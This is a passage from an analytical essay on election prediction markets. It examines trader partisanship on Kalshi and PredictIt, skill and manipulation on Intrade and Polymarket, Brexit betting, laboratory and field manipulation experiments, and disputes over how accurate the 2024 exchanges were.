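Crane and Strumpf suggest the favourite-longshot bias as another explanation, since Harris contracts cost about 40 cents and offered the bigger payout. But a 40-cent contract is hardly a long shot, and Kalshi's worst losses come on contracts below 10 cents. The bias should also have drawn people who made two to ten trades to Harris, yet they put most of their money on Trump. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that experienced accounts also lose money on cheap Polymarket contracts.

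The way the groups were formed may matter more. Someone who bought Trump contracts and later sold them at a profit had made two trades and so left the one-trade group, while someone who bought Harris contracts and watched them fall may have given up and stayed in it. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that traders' wins and losses partly determined which group they ended up in. They also find that the side traders took accounts for about half of the differences in returns. So the one-trade users were wrong about 2024, but this doesn't establish that they were unusually partisan.

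A better test is whether traders from Republican areas bet more on Republicans than traders from Democratic areas did. Crane and Strumpf's main measure splits each trader between the parties according to the vote in their zip code, so someone from a zip code that voted 80% for Trump counts as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. By this measure, "Republicans" with one trade put 6.8 percentage points more of their money on Republican contracts than "Democrats" did. Among traders with more than 100 trades, there was no gap.

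Splitting traders this way understates any gap. For example, two zip codes might have equal numbers of traders, one 60% Republican and the other 40%. If every Republican bets only on Trump and every Democrat only on Harris, the true gap is 100 points. Traders in the first zip code put 60% of their money on Trump, and those in the second put 40%. The measure then gives Republicans an average of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% and Democrats an average of 48%, a gap of four points.

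Two of the paper's other measures largely avoid this problem. One compares traders from zip codes that voted more than 75% Republican with traders from zip codes that voted less than 25% Republican. The other uses a regression to estimate how much the betting would differ between an entirely Democratic zip code and an entirely Republican one.

| Trades made | Gap with split traders | Gap between strongly partisan zip codes | Regression estimate |
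|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 points | 31 points | 51 points |
| 2–10 | 6.9 points | 37 points | 56 points |
| 11–100 | 4.5 points | 7 points | 30 points |
| More than 100 | −0.2 points | −2.5 points | 8 points |

Casual traders were therefore much more partisan than a 7-point gap suggests. The decline among heavy traders appears on every measure, although the regression estimate for them is imprecise, with a range of −3 to 24 points.

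Traders living in zip codes that had swung towards Trump since 2020 also bet more on Republicans. Among zip codes with the same 2024 vote, traders bet less on Republicans where the 2020 vote had been more Republican. Traders may have noticed the swing where they lived, which would count as information. Crane and Strumpf think it more likely that casual Trump buyers happened to live in the places that swung, because heavy traders' bets did not follow local politics.

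Among people who made more than 5,000 trades, 92% of the volume came from two-sided traders, who held positions on both sides of a contract. Crane and Strumpf count traders as two-sided if at least 10% of their money in the main contracts was on the side they bet less on. Many were presumably market makers, who care little about who wins.

The remaining heavy traders mostly bet one way, and they were still partisan. Among those with more than 100 trades, the gap between strongly Republican and strongly Democratic zip codes was 20 points, compared with 31 to 37 points for casual traders. So traders who take a position on the outcome are somewhat less partisan when they trade more, but the overall gap disappears mainly because so much of the volume comes from people who take no position.

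Whether this protects the price depends on how two-sided traders choose their quotes. If they have a good estimate of the odds, they will sell to excited partisans without moving the price much. If they only adjust their quotes until buying and selling balance, a wave of partisan buying will move the price even though they aren't partisan themselves. Knowing their zip codes isn't enough to tell which they do.

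Crane and Strumpf's second piece of evidence is that heavy traders paid fair prices. The positions of traders with more than 5,000 trades won 50.8% of the time, close to the 51.8% implied by the prices they paid. Users who made only one trade won 27.5% of the time, while their prices implied 43.8%. But anyone who buys both sides in equal amounts will appear to pay fair prices, even in a badly biased market. If Trump contracts cost 40 cents when they should cost 60, a trader who buys one Trump contract and one Harris contract pays $1 in total and wins exactly one of the two bets. The test therefore shows that two-sided traders didn't overpay for trading, but not that the market price was right.

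The one-sided heavy traders did far better. They won 59.6% of their positions, when the prices implied they would win 51.0%. They had mostly bet on Trump, and Crane and Strumpf say one election isn't enough to tell judgement from luck.

Kalshi's price also closely followed prices on Polymarket, Betfair and British bookmakers. A heavy trader could have kept Kalshi in line with Polymarket without knowing anything about the election. In that case, the partisans or experts who set the price might have been on Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf say they can't tell from their data where the price originated. Kalshi supplied the data and has a commercial interest in the answer.

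### PredictIt's traders in 2016

Crane and Strumpf got traders' party registration from PredictIt, which they couldn't get from Kalshi. They looked at 962 people who bought shares in PredictIt's 2016 market on Trump against Clinton, when the cap on investments was $850.

| Registered party | Traders | Shares bought | Share of those on Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 178 | 694,405 | 36% |
| Republican | 61 | 104,567 | 58% |
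| Independent | 4 | 44,794 | 40% |
| Another party, or none recorded | 719 | 2,769,592 | 59% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats on PredictIt is 22 points. Crane and Strumpf call it several times larger than the gaps on Kalshi, and take this as a sign that the cap kept profit-seeking traders from dominating. But they compare registered party members on PredictIt with the split traders on Kalshi, whose gap is artificially small. Among casual traders in strongly partisan zip codes, Kalshi's gap was 31 to 37 points, larger than PredictIt's.

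That comparison isn't fair to Kalshi either, because PredictIt's 22 points cover heavy traders as well as casual ones. Averaging the four regression estimates for Kalshi, weighted by how much each group spent on party-aligned contracts, gives a rough market-wide figure of about 20 points, or from 13 to 30 given the uncertainty about heavy traders. Weighting by trading volume instead gives about 10, but 20 is probably the better match because PredictIt's figure counts purchases. By this estimate, spending was about as partisan in the capped market as in the uncapped one.

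Zip codes seem a reasonable stand-in for party. Among 46,739 PredictIt accounts registered with a major party, the share of Republicans rose almost one for one with the local Republican vote. The 22-point figure is weaker evidence because it rests on a small number of people. Only 239 of the 962 traders were registered as Democrats or Republicans, and they bought 22% of the shares. The 719 with another party or none recorded bought 77%, so the politics of the traders who bought most of the shares is unknown.

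PredictIt's records also count shares, not dollars, and Trump's shares cost only 22 cents the day before the election. If traders had paid 30 cents on average for Trump and 70 for Clinton, the Republicans who put 58% of their shares on Trump would have put only 37% of their money on him, and the Democrats 19%. There would still be an 18-point gap, but both groups would have put most of their money on Clinton.

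Some partisans bet against their own candidate. Clinton donors put a share of their purchases on Trump that was 31 points higher than that of otherwise similar traders. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as hedging. A Clinton donor who hedges raises Trump's price even though she wants Clinton to win, and she isn't trying to forecast the result.

### Skilled accounts on Polymarket

Polymarket's trades are public, and researchers can follow its accounts for years. The records don't reveal anyone's politics, but they can show whether the same accounts keep making good trades. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* summarises an April 2026 study, written with three co-authors, that tested this on trading from 2023 to 2025. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that the data cover 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets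 and $13.76 billion.

With so many accounts, some will make a fortune by luck, so the study compared each account's profit with what the same trades would have earned if a coin toss had decided which side to take. An account that bet $1 million on one election could make a huge profit and still fail this test, because half of the coin tosses would have made the same profit. An account that made hundreds of smaller trades and was usually on the right side would pass.

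About 3.1% of accounts, or some 54,000, were classed as skilled winners. Large profits were a poor guide to skill, since only 12% of the most profitable accounts qualified, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*. LeCompte (2026) reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of the skilled accounts qualified again when the researchers tested them on trades that hadn't been used to select them. By luck alone, only about 3% would have done so.

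Gomez-Cram says these accounts generate most of Polymarket's price discovery, the process by which new information gets into the price. Their trades predicted later prices and final outcomes, and they reacted to news as soon as it arrived. The other accounts made most of the trading volume but didn't make prices more accurate, and their losses funded the skilled traders' profits. This is better support for the marginal-trader hypothesis than anything from Iowa or Kalshi, because it comes from measuring what happened to prices after people traded. It is also a reason for caution about Kalshi, where Crane and Strumpf infer who set the price largely from who traded most, a method that would have identified the wrong traders on Polymarket.

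The skilled accounts, together with the market makers (0.1% of accounts), took a little over 30% of all profits. Most of the rest went to accounts that couldn't be distinguished from lucky ones. Wealthier traders have more influence on the price, so much of the profit goes to increasing the influence of people who may be no better informed than the losers.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues are more doubtful about skill. In 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion, they found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Users who did well one month were only slightly more likely to do well the next, and even that may not reflect skill. One reason is that losing traders tend to leave, so earlier winners are overrepresented among the accounts still trading a few months later. Akey and colleagues also found that insider trading was unlikely to explain the biggest winners'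 results. Gomez-Cram's study flagged 1,950 accounts that might have traded on non-public information, a small fraction of the skilled accounts.

Neither finding is specific to elections. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) notes that the skill test covers the whole exchange, where sport, politics and cryptocurrency dominate, and gives no separate figure for each. Someone who reacts quickly to football injuries may count as skilled but know nothing useful about how Pennsylvania will vote. Fast reactions also help more in a market that settles tonight than in one where the main question is whether the polls are wrong. The share of skilled traders in an election market could therefore be much larger or smaller than 3.1%, and some of the traders counted as skilled may well be partisans there.

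### The returns of makers and takers

Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly posted offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted others' offers. The same split appears on Kalshi, which calls the two roles makers and takers. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compared their returns on 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025. The average return on a contract was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers. Both averages are low because each contract counts equally, and buyers of the cheapest contracts lose most of their money. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

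Makers can earn more than takers without knowing more. In the inflation market described earlier, one person was bidding 28 cents and another was asking 32. If the contract was really worth 30 cents, a maker who bought at 28 gained two cents on average, and a taker who bought at 32 lost two cents plus a fee. The maker risks someone with fresh news accepting the offer before the maker can cancel it. A good return shows that a maker avoided this often enough, which takes attention but not necessarily any insight into inflation. Similarly, Iowa's 22 marginal traders in 1988, whom Forsythe and colleagues identified by the offers they posted, may have earned some of their 9.6% return by waiting for others to accept those offers.

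In Bürgi and colleagues' model, people with stronger views become takers because they would rather pay more than risk missing the bet. That would fit partisans, though partisans aren't part of the model. The model reproduces Kalshi's returns by assuming that traders disagree modestly and that they all tend to overestimate small probabilities slightly.

Kalshi's makers, the traders who post offers, bought 43.5% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less, and they lost money on them, as other buyers did. In the Iowa markets, traders who posted offers avoided most of the mistakes that others made, but Kalshi's makers shared the most common one, overpaying for low-priced contracts. As a result, no unbiased group was trading at the margin to correct the price.

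Low-priced contracts also lost money where larger sums were traded. Bürgi and colleagues' estimates imply that a contract with a closing price of 5 cents lost an average of 2.2 cents in the fifth of Kalshi markets with the least trading and 1.5 cents in the fifth with the most. When the markets are sorted by average trade size instead, the estimated loss is about two cents both where trades were smallest and where they were largest.

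## When the largest bettors are partisan or wrong

Large bets can make a price less accurate, because a rich trader influences it more than a poor one, whether informed or not. The biggest bettor in Intrade's 2012 presidential market lost nearly $7 million, while the biggest in Polymarket's 2024 market made about $80 million. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, most of the money was on the losing side.

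### The Romney buyer on Intrade

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined every trade in Intrade's 2012 market, which had 6,300 accounts and over $230 million in bets. The records contained no names. One account, which they call Trader B, bought contracts on Mitt Romney and sold contracts on Barack Obama, and lost $6.9 million when Romney lost. Trader B supplied about a quarter of the money bet on Romney over the two-year cycle, and a third in the last two weeks.

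The traders with the next two largest stakes, $2.1 million and $535,000, bet mainly on Obama and made $867,000 and $319,000. Trader B had more than twice as much at risk as the two of them combined.

For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's contract cost 5 to 10 cents less on Intrade than on Betfair. A rough calculation suggests that Trader B's money could account for that gap. When Romney's contract costs 30 cents, his backers put up $30 for every $70 from the other side. Without Trader B's third of that money, they would have put up $20. If everyone else had spent the same sums, the price would have been 20/90, or 22 cents. The real effect was probably smaller, because more people would have bought Romney's contract at a lower price.

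Trader B's influence was easiest to see on election day. By mid-afternoon, the order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents on the dollar, and offers of more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Intrade's prices barely moved for hours, while Betfair's shifted towards Obama. At 7:30pm, Intrade still had 15,000 Obama contracts on offer at about 70. Each would pay $10 if Obama won, so buying them all would have cost over $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to the exchange at short notice. Trader B spent more than $375,000 over the next 90 minutes to hold the price, then pulled out at 9pm. Obama's price quickly rose to Betfair's level.

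Trader B may have believed in Romney's chances. Someone who did could have bought Romney's contract on Betfair, where it was consistently cheaper, but Americans had difficulty betting there, so Rothschild and Sethi don't rule out this explanation. It doesn't fit the last evening well, though, because a buyer looking for value had no reason to keep bidding 30 cents for Romney while his chances were falling.

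Hedging is another possibility. In 2004, US share prices rose and fell with George W. Bush's chances, so an investor who stood to lose from a rise in shares could have bought the Republican's contract as insurance. That wouldn't have worked in 2012. During the first debate, Obama's contract fell from 71 cents to 66, but share-price futures slipped slightly instead of rising. This also makes it unlikely that Trader B was trying to lift the stock market for a profit. Trader B could still have been hedging against some narrower risk.

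Rothschild and Sethi find a political motive more plausible. Donors and volunteers may abandon a candidate who looks certain to lose, and $6.9 million was small next to the $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race. The timing fits too, because Trader B gave up defending the price when Colorado's polls closed, and no other swing state was still voting by then. This evidence is circumstantial, and Rothschild and Sethi doubt that any political scheme achieved much, because anyone could compare Intrade with Betfair and see that their prices differed.

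### The French trader on Polymarket

The Polymarket accounts that put about $30 million on Trump in October 2024 belonged to a French trader who calls himself Théo and says he used to trade for banks. According to Sherwood News, four of the accounts held roughly a quarter of the contracts that would pay out if Trump won the Electoral College, and more than 40% of those that would pay out if he won the popular vote. Théo couldn't have sold these contracts without crashing the price.

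Observers had little information at first. Harry Crane told DL News that either one big buyer was moving the market irrationally, or a well-informed buyer was moving it rationally. According to Crane and Strumpf, Sethi suggested to the Wall Street Journal that manipulation probably explained the high price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's background and motive became known. Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation, according to The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets* (2024).

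The way Théo traded supports his claim that he only wanted to make money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *The French ‘whale’ who made massive pro-Trump bets* that one of Théo's accounts made over 450 bets in ten hours, some as small as $5. Théo said he split his orders to keep the price from rising before he had finished buying. Someone who wanted voters to see a high price for Trump would have had no reason to do that. Trader B, by contrast, had placed many large, visible orders.

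It is harder to say whether Théo was well informed. *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win* (Packer, 2024) reprints an article by the journalist Joe Nocera, who interviewed Théo for The Free Press. Théo thought polls missed Trump voters who wouldn't admit their preference. In mid-October he asked the polling firm YouGov to survey about 1,200 people in each of three swing states and ask how they thought their neighbours would vote.

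| State | Respondents' own vote | Respondents' guess about their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Harris 49, Trump 46 | Trump 52, Harris 37 |
| Pennsylvania | Harris 49, Trump 47 | Trump 52, Harris 37 |
| Wisconsin | Trump 48, Harris 47 | Trump 52, Harris 36 |

After seeing the results, Théo raised his stake to $80 million. Supporters of uncapped markets hope for traders like him, with enough at stake to pay for new research. But he had bet the first $30 million before commissioning the poll, relying on the public record of polling errors in 2016 and 2020. The neighbour question also greatly overstated Trump's lead in the three states, which Trump won by less than two points each.

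Théo concluded that Trump had a 90% chance of winning. He reasoned that Harris needed all three states and had about a 40% chance in each, which gave her at best a 10% chance overall. If the states were independent, her chance would be 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But the same swing in opinion affects all three, and if they always voted together, it would be 40%. The 60% he used for Trump in each state also matched Polymarket's prices, which his purchases may have helped to raise.

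Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor facing a price of 60 cents should stake 75% of their wealth if they put the chance of winning at 90%, but only 12.5% if they put it at 65%. Théo sold nearly all his liquid assets to pay for his position. He may well have been right that the polls understated Trump's support, but one victory can't show that his 90% estimate was better than the market's 60%.

Théo put his profit from the bets at $85 million. The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis linked nine accounts to him, with a net profit of nearly $79 million, according to The Block.

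Nobody has measured exactly how far Théo moved the price. Crane and Strumpf found that between 7 October and 5 November, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5 cents, which was 2.4 cents above Kalshi's and one to two cents above Betfair's and the bookmakers'. They don't estimate how much of the gap he caused. The gap could understate his effect, since traders elsewhere may have bid prices up in response to Polymarket's. If we extrapolate from Tsang and Yang's estimate of market depth in October, net buying of $30 million would have raised the price by about 7 cents.

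Trump was also the favourite on exchanges where Théo wasn't betting his millions. On one day in October, Strobel (2024) found Trump's contract at 59.9 cents on Polymarket, 58 on Kalshi and 56 on PredictIt, which still had its $850 cap. Théo's buying therefore can't easily explain more than a few cents of Trump's lead, unless traders on the other exchanges were copying Polymarket's prices.

### Large bets on Remain

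Before the Brexit vote of 23 June 2016, newspapers reported that most bets were on Leave but most of the money was on Remain. William Hill, Britain's largest bookmaker, gave figures that support both claims. Ladbrokes gave a figure only for the money.

| Bookmaker and date of figures | Money on Remain | Number of bets on Leave |
|---|---|---|
| William Hill, 21 June | 75% | 75% |
| William Hill, 22 June | 66% | 69% |
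| Ladbrokes, bets placed on 21 June | 75% | Not given |

The 21 June figures come from Lusher (2016), in *EU referendum odds*, and the others from City AM's *EU referendum*. William Hill's two sets of figures differ by more than one day's betting would normally explain, so they may cover different periods. Betfred's head of political trading also forecast that £25 million of the industry's £30 million would go on Remain.

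Many people took the large bets as a sign of knowledge. Shortly before the EU referendum, an article in The Conversation said that people "in the know" generally bet large sums, and suggested following the money. By polling day, bettors had traded £55 million on Betfair, and the price implied an 86% chance of Remain winning, according to IBTimes UK's *EU referendum*. Leave won with 52% of the vote. London South East reported that, according to Ladbrokes, big bets had favoured Remain all day, but that by 2:10 the next morning the bookmaker's odds made Leave the favourite.

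The split between the number of bets and the amount of money staked was weaker evidence than it looked. If a bookmaker takes bets so that it pays out the same amount whichever side wins, and Remain has an implied chance of 80%, then 80% of the money must be on Remain. Knowing that most of the money was on Remain therefore adds little to knowing that Remain was the favourite.

The odds also affect how much people stake. William Hill's figures for 22 June show that the average Remain bet was about 4.3 times the average Leave bet. But at that day's odds, winning £10 required a stake of £45 on Remain or £3.33 on Leave, a ratio of more than 13 to one. Remain bettors may therefore have staked more because of the odds, without being richer or more confident. This comparison is rough because many customers had bet earlier, when the odds were closer.

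Some of the bets were large, though. William Hill took stakes of up to £100,000, and Business Insider's *BREXIT BETTING* reported that the biggest bet on Remain was ten times the biggest on Leave. Before the vote, Matthew Shaddick, head of political betting at Ladbrokes, told Lusher that people tend to bet on what they want to happen, and that affluent people were possibly more likely to want Remain and could afford larger bets. That would explain the larger Remain bets even if those bettors knew no more than anyone else. Shaddick himself put Remain's chances at 67%, well below the market's estimate.

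William Hill's head of pre-match betting admitted to a similar worry. In the 2015 general election, many small bettors had backed an outright Conservative majority and won, though the bookmakers had thought it unlikely. He wondered whether the number of bets on Leave meant that the odds were wrong again. Small bettors like long odds, so they'll sometimes win by luck. An event with a 14% chance happens about one time in seven, so the referendum result doesn't prove that the price was wrong. The referendum does show that large bets can lean heavily towards one side without anyone having inside knowledge of the result.

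### When a manipulator could help

Some traders may lose money in one market to gain something elsewhere. In September 2024, Polymarket users accused wealthy traders of pushing the price in the presidential market to win a $4 million side market that depended on it, according to Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?*. In August 2026, the newspaper Haaretz suggested that an account with about $40,000 on Benjamin Netanyahu remaining Israel's prime minister might be trying to influence the odds, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). Neither report proves what the traders intended. Hall warns in *Building the truth machine* that manipulation matters more now that CNN and CNBC broadcast these prices to millions of viewers.

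A manipulator could also make prices more accurate. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator has a target price, and their dislike of missing it grows as the square of the gap between the target and the actual price. Other traders adjust for the manipulation they expect, and the part they can't predict gives informed traders more money to win.

The earlier example of Kyle's model shows how this could work. Noise orders had a standard deviation of 10,000 contracts, and only one trader could cover the $400 cost of research. Suppose a manipulator arrives whose unpredictable orders have a standard deviation of 17,300. The variances add, so total noise is √(10,000² + 17,300²), or about 20,000 contracts, and a second trader can now profit from research. With n informed traders, the remaining error in the price has a standard deviation of s/√(n + 1), where s is 10 cents. Adding the second trader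 therefore reduces that standard deviation from 7.1 cents to 5.8.

A smaller manipulator might not improve the price. If the unpredictable orders had a standard deviation of 10,000 contracts, two researchers would earn only about $333 each, so the second would stay out and the price would be no more accurate than before. Traders also need a good idea of which way manipulators lean, and enough time, money and tolerance for risk to bet against them.

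Even then, accuracy improves only on average. In the market with two researchers, an unexpected purchase of 20,000 contracts would still raise the price by almost 5 cents. On Intrade, few traders could have expected someone to spend $375,000 in one evening propping up Romney's price, and those who noticed couldn't fund their accounts in time. A single manipulator who surprises everyone may distort the price, even if prices are more accurate in the long run because traders expect manipulation.

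### Laboratory tests

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in a 2006 experiment, described in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011). Traders exchanged an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it wouldn't pay, and the other half knew the second, so together they had enough information to work out its value. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew which way these manipulators wanted to push the price, as the theory requires. They allowed for the upward pressure, and the manipulation failed.

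In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who couldn't trade and had to judge the asset's value from its price. Some traders earned a bonus when observers guessed a particular value. These traders tried to move the price, but this didn't make the observers' guesses less accurate. In both experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses, so large attempts to move the price were expensive.

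Deck, Lin and Porter removed that cost by paying manipulators only for how badly observers invested on the basis of the market. Eight traders each started every round with 300 units of experimental money and a clue about the asset's value that was right two times in three. In most rounds of one session, they faced a manipulator who knew the true value and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market.

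The table shows how closely the average price in each round followed the price that all eight clues together would have justified.

| Session | Money in the market | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 2,400 | 0.69 |
| No manipulator, more money | 3,600 | 0.59 |
| Manipulator in most rounds | 3,600 with a manipulator, 2,400 without | 0.02 |

The manipulators destroyed almost all the information in the average price. Adding money without a manipulator didn't make prices more informative. But the outstanding bids and offers remained informative even in the session with manipulators, so a careful observer could have learned more from them than from the trades.

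Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators by choosing them from people who had traded in earlier sessions, while the opposing traders were new. They ran only one session of each kind, so the result depends heavily on a single group of eight traders. Nobody could join the market to exploit the manipulator, and money didn't carry over between rounds, so traders who won from the manipulator had no more influence in the next round. The experiment shows what a rich manipulator can do when nobody else can bring in money, but not whether a manipulator would attract informed traders.

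Trader B had a much smaller share of the market's money than these manipulators did. He supplied a third of the money bet on Romney, but because Romney's price was about 30 cents, that was only about 10% of all the money in the market. It was enough to move the price several cents but far too little to make the price useless, since Obama remained the clear favourite.

### Random bets in real markets

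Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf collected cases of suspected manipulation in US election betting from the early 20th century. In 2000 they also tried to manipulate prices themselves, placing 15 bets in two related Iowa markets on the presidential election. Deck and colleagues quote Rhode and Strumpf's conclusion that prices almost always moved at first, then soon returned close to where they had been. The economist Colin Camerer found a similar pattern at racetracks, where the effect of large bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. But he cancelled his bets after 12 minutes, so other bettors didn't have to offset them.

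Historical cases are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem by choosing bets at random. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in mana, a currency that could be converted into donations to charity. In each market, the researchers raised the price by 5 points, lowered it by 5 points or did nothing. Without any correction, the raised and lowered markets would have stayed 10 points apart.

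| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the price change caused by the manipulation remained after two months. This is strong evidence against the view that other traders always undo a manipulation quickly, though the markets were tiny. They had an average of 27 traders each, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where moving the price would cost more than 200 mana, or $2.

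Traders could expect to earn almost nothing by correcting such a price, though some might have done it for a place on the leaderboard. In a market like the one Rasooly and Rozzi simulate, where the automated market maker holds 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, moving the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 mana. A trader who knows that 50% is right can expect to gain 5 mana, or five US cents, by moving it all the way back.

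Busier markets recovered faster. In the week after the bets, traders reversed 33% of the price change the bets had caused in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the rest. In the top quarter, which averaged 56 traders, they reversed 37%. Recent activity made a larger difference. Traders reversed 51% of the change in markets that had more trading in the previous 24 hours, and 19% in quieter ones.

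Traders also undid more of the push when outside information was available. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had a question on the same event, they undid 47% of it in a week, compared with 23% elsewhere. Several of these differences are only weakly significant, and Rasooly and Rozzi didn't choose which markets were busy or had a Metaculus forecast, so other features of those markets may explain the differences. But the pattern fits cases from larger markets, such as Iowa's 2020 market, where traders could see polls and other exchanges' prices and reversed a jump of nearly 7 cents in two hours.

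The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points, raising some and lowering others. The two groups of prices drew closer over the next six days but remained apart. They seemed to correct faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were more active. The average bet cost only $15.72, so the follow-up doesn't show how traders would react to someone spending millions.

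Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of the same size might last longer in a very large market. Undoing it would take more money, and other traders might assume that anyone who had spent so much must know something. Théo's bets led people to ask whether he did. But a large market also offers much bigger profits for correcting an error, and Rasooly and Rozzi haven't tested which effect is stronger.

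### The money on the other side

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, 11 traders with widely differing beliefs undo only about 40% of a push to the price, because each will risk only a limited sum betting against it. They undo more of it when there are more of them or when their beliefs are closer together. If everyone adopts the market price as their own estimate, nobody trades against the push and it lasts indefinitely.

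Smart and colleagues reached similar conclusions by simulating a market with one very rich, biased trader. The distortion grew with the trader's error and share of the money, but in most runs other bettors soon corrected it. At each step, bettors mixed their old estimates with a fresh signal about public opinion, and the correction took longer when they gave more weight to the old estimates. A bettor who keeps 30% of the old estimate at each step retains 9% of a mistake after two steps, while one who keeps 90% retains 81%. The distortion also lasted longer when bettors gave weight to the market price itself.

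Smart and colleagues recommend considering limits on individual trades or budgets. Such limits would have stopped Théo, whose bets pushed the price towards the eventual result, as well as Trader B, whose bets pushed it away. Because the simulation has a fixed set of bettors who receive their information free, it can't show whether a biased rich trader would draw in new money or pay for better research, which is the main reason Hanson and Oprea expect manipulators to help.

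The formula for logarithmic bettors shows roughly how much money other traders need to offset a rich trader's error. Suppose someone with $30 million thinks an event has a 65% chance when the true figure is 50%. To keep the price within 2 cents of 50 cents, traders who know the true probability need $195 million, or 6.5 times as much. That money can belong to one person or a thousand, as long as they all bet in proportion to their wealth.

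The number of traders matters much more when each will risk only a small sum. A trader who spends $30 million on contracts at 60 cents needs others to put up $20 million on the other side. If each of them has $100,000 and will risk at most 5% of it on one event, that takes 4,000 people.

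## Small-stake and large-stake markets on the 2024 US election

In autumn 2024, PredictIt capped bets on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris at $850, while Polymarket and, from October, Kalshi had practically no limit. The largest legal bet for an American rose from $850 to $7 million, according to Jacobin's *Gambling on the Wisdom of Crowds Is a Bad Bet* (2026). In mid-September, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) put Polymarket's presidential market at $910 million and PredictIt's at $37 million.

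Two studies ranked these exchanges by accuracy and got opposite orders. Clinton and Huang found that PredictIt got 93% of its contracts right, Kalshi 78% and Polymarket 67%. Crane and Strumpf scored the presidential race day by day and found Polymarket the most accurate and PredictIt the least. Both can be correct because Clinton and Huang's percentages cover everything each exchange listed, while Crane and Strumpf's daily scores cover a race that all three listed.

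### What the 93% counts

Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political contracts traded on these three exchanges and the Iowa market in the last five weeks of the campaign. The percentages cover all contracts still active on election eve. A contract counts as right if its price predicted the outcome better than chance, which in effect means the price was above 50 cents for an event that happened or below 50 cents for one that didn't. The measure therefore treats prices of 51 and 99 cents the same.

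An exchange can therefore raise its percentage by listing more contracts with nearly certain outcomes. The table shows three invented exchanges with 100 contracts each. On all three, 97-cent favourites win 97% of the time and 60-cent favourites win 60%, so their prices are perfectly calibrated.

| Invented exchange | Contracts with a 97-cent favourite | Contracts with a 60-cent favourite | Share right, on average |
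|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 93% |
| B | 49 | 51 | 78% |
| C | 20 | 80 | 67% |

These percentages match the published ones, though the real mixes may have been quite different. The count can also make an exchange with unusual contracts look more accurate than it is. If an exchange splits the winning margin into ten brackets and none costs more than 50 cents, nine of the ten will count as right whatever happens.

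The exchanges listed different types of contracts. Kalshi, and especially Polymarket, offered many on what Clinton and Huang call niche or low-information events, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that these were the least accurate. When Clinton and Huang controlled for contract type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Contracts with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

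Those adjusted results are better evidence against large stakes than the 93% is. The comparison is still imperfect because contracts of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. A contract on who will win a safe state is the same type as one on who will win Wisconsin, and PredictIt listed only two of the seven battleground states. The result on trading volume has a similar weakness. People trade most when an outcome is in doubt, so the busiest contracts of any type are probably the hardest to predict.

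Jack Such, who leads media relations for Kalshi, told DL News in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". He said exchanges should be judged by calibration, and that Kalshi was almost perfectly accurate by that measure. Kalshi was still making this argument in September 2026, when Fortune reported Kalshi's claim that events with a 60% chance on the exchange happen nearly 60% of the time.

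Such has a point about the percentages. If an exchange's favourites cost 67 cents on average, they should win 67% of the time, and a higher figure would be a sign of bad prices. But an exchange can be well calibrated at 60 cents and still misprice contracts badly at other prices, as Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi, where the cheapest contracts made heavy losses. Calibration across an exchange is also weak evidence of accuracy in a single election, because one swing in opinion can decide hundreds of contracts at once.

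Others have used the percentages to argue for caps. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, concedes that the exchanges differ in many ways but considers the ranking consistent with the idea that caps on each trader keep large positions from dominating the price. According to DL News, Clinton and Huang also suspect that Polymarket's lack of caps hurt its accuracy, and the article cites Théo, the French trader who bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump. His bets can't explain much of the 67%, however, because he bet on the presidential election, and the national presidential market was relatively accurate. He must not have traded most of the contracts that lowered Polymarket's percentage.

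### The contests that PredictIt shared with Kalshi

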